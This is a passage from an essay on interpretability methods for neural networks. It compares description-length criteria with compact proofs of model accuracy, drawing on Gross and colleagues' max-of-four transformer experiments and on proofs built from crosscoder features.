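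The standard reply is that a program written in one general-purpose programming language can run in another with a translator, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. This helps when two descriptions differ greatly in length, but a translator could easily take thousands of bits, and the two versions of the left-pair variable differ by only 39 bits.

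A language also can't give every explanation a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes that at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description length of $k$ bits or less. A researcher who gives some explanations shorter descriptions has to give others longer ones, so fixing the language before comparing explanations prevents the worst abuses, but it doesn't settle which language is right. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to components that people find easier to interpret. Under such a code, compression leads to better explanations, but the researcher has to know what people find easy to interpret before writing the code.

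### Turning an explanation into a proof

The compact proofs method tests an explanation by what it lets someone prove about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs that a network's average accuracy is at least some number $b$. Proving that it is at least zero is trivial. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof includes a record of every calculation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high $b$ in far fewer steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity.

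Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

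One of their proofs uses the explanation as follows:

1. A general argument about this type of network shows that it gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. For 5, 60, 12, 30, the simpler sequences combine 60 and 30 with either 5 or 12, or with neither.
2. A program uses the network's weights to check the simpler sequences. It assumes the least favorable order for the numbers before the last.
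3. The program counts the original sequences that these checks cover. Their share of all sequences is the guaranteed accuracy.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For example, they group together all numbers far enough below the largest and check only the worst case. They also replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the approximation errors are as harmful as possible.

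Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. The table gives approximate averages for some of them, with proof length measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers, with a careful bound on the errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
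| Group small numbers, with a cruder bound | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the last number's direct effect on the output, with a crude bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. For longer sequences of 20 numbers, where running every input is infeasible, it guaranteed an average of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

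The strength of the guarantee depended on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. Some proof strategies assume that the network's attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption. Across all the strategies Gross and colleagues compared, however, those that used more understanding of the network gave weaker guarantees, because they also compressed the network more and so lost more information.

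### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. A network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Most of these errors don't reinforce one another in practice, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

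Proof length doesn't always favor the coarser explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wilson Wu and others of networks that learned operations from group theory, in which a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

The 2026 paper shows how, in principle, to construct proofs automatically instead of writing a new one by hand for each network and task. The method uses a *crosscoder*, a dictionary of features that describes many layers at once. The proof approximates each neuron by its strongest feature and treats the contributions of other features as error. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted on average for 30 percent of the features' total contribution to a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 60 percent, and the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activity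 almost as well as before. The method gives useful bounds for single layers, but the errors are still too large for any useful guarantee about a whole model.

### Which details make a proof longer

In the equality network, merging values shortens a proof only if the proof can show that the merged values have the same effect without trying each combination. Running all 81 inputs takes 81 checks. A proof could instead compute the activity pattern for each of the nine left pairs and nine right pairs, then test the later layers on the 49 combinations of seven left patterns with seven right ones. Two-valued variables leave only four combinations, but the proof must also establish that all six "different" patterns have the same effect. Trying them all would remove the saving, whereas a general fact could cover all six in fewer steps, for instance that the later layers respond only to whether the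 neurons' total activity is above zero.

Proof length is more selective than the merging procedure, which combines any values with the same effect. Merging values shortens a proof only if they have that effect for a common reason, much as cohesion requires. Merging 3 with 22 would not shorten the proof if the two numbers led to the same result by unrelated routes.

Proof length is less suitable as a penalty on components, because irrelevant parts of the network can make a proof longer even when the explanation doesn't mention them. In the networks that find the largest number, the order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing one part that carries information about order left the average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93 percent. A proportional explanation can leave this part out, but a proof has to show that it does no harm. The last number's direct effect on the output is similarly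 negligible, yet a crude bound on it reduced the guarantee to almost nothing.

| Needless detail | Effect on description length | Effect on proof length |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values for states with the same effect | Usually adds bits, unless grouping the states costs more | Adds steps if a short argument could cover the states together |
| Separate values for identical states, as in the nine-valued variable | Adds bits | Adds steps, since identical states need only one check |
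| Components that don't affect the output | Adds bits if the explanation includes them | Adds steps even if the explanation omits them |
| Answers built into the alignment map | Adds bits if the sender has to write out the map | Gives no help, since the proof has to follow from the network's own weights |

Proof length, like description length, depends on a convention, because the number of steps varies with the system of rules used to write the proof. Gross and colleagues allow any system in which the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length, and they compare strategies by counting arithmetic operations. This makes their comparisons consistent, but a small difference between two proofs could disappear under another way of counting.

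### Average accuracy and single outputs

Proportionality, at least in examples like Sophie's peck, concerns the cause of a single event. But a proof that a network is right at least 95 percent of the time doesn't explain why it answered 60 on a particular occasion.

One reply is that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and establish something about each case before averaging. If the network passes the relevant checks for 5, 60, 12, 30, the proof shows that it would still answer 60 if the first three numbers came in a different order, so their order is superfluous. A shorter proof that groups all sufficiently small numbers can also leave out the exact values 5 and 12. In both cases, the proof identifies something that is *enough* for the output, in Yablo's sense. It doesn't show that the output *required* it, because the same answer might follow from a more general condition that nobody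 has proved sufficient. The network may also be right about sequences that a proof doesn't cover, as it is for nearly all of those outside the 70.2 percent guarantee.

A bound on accuracy also doesn't explain the network's mistakes. Gross and colleagues chose accuracy for their experiments, but their method works with any formally defined score. Scoring whether the network agrees with a high-level model after an interchange intervention would give a proven lower bound on IIA. A researcher could then compare a two-valued variable with a seven-valued one by how many proof steps each needs for the same bound. If the coarser variable had a shorter proof but a lower bound, the researcher would still have to decide how much fidelity to give up for the shorter proof, since steps and accuracy, unlike the two lengths that MDL adds together, have no common unit.
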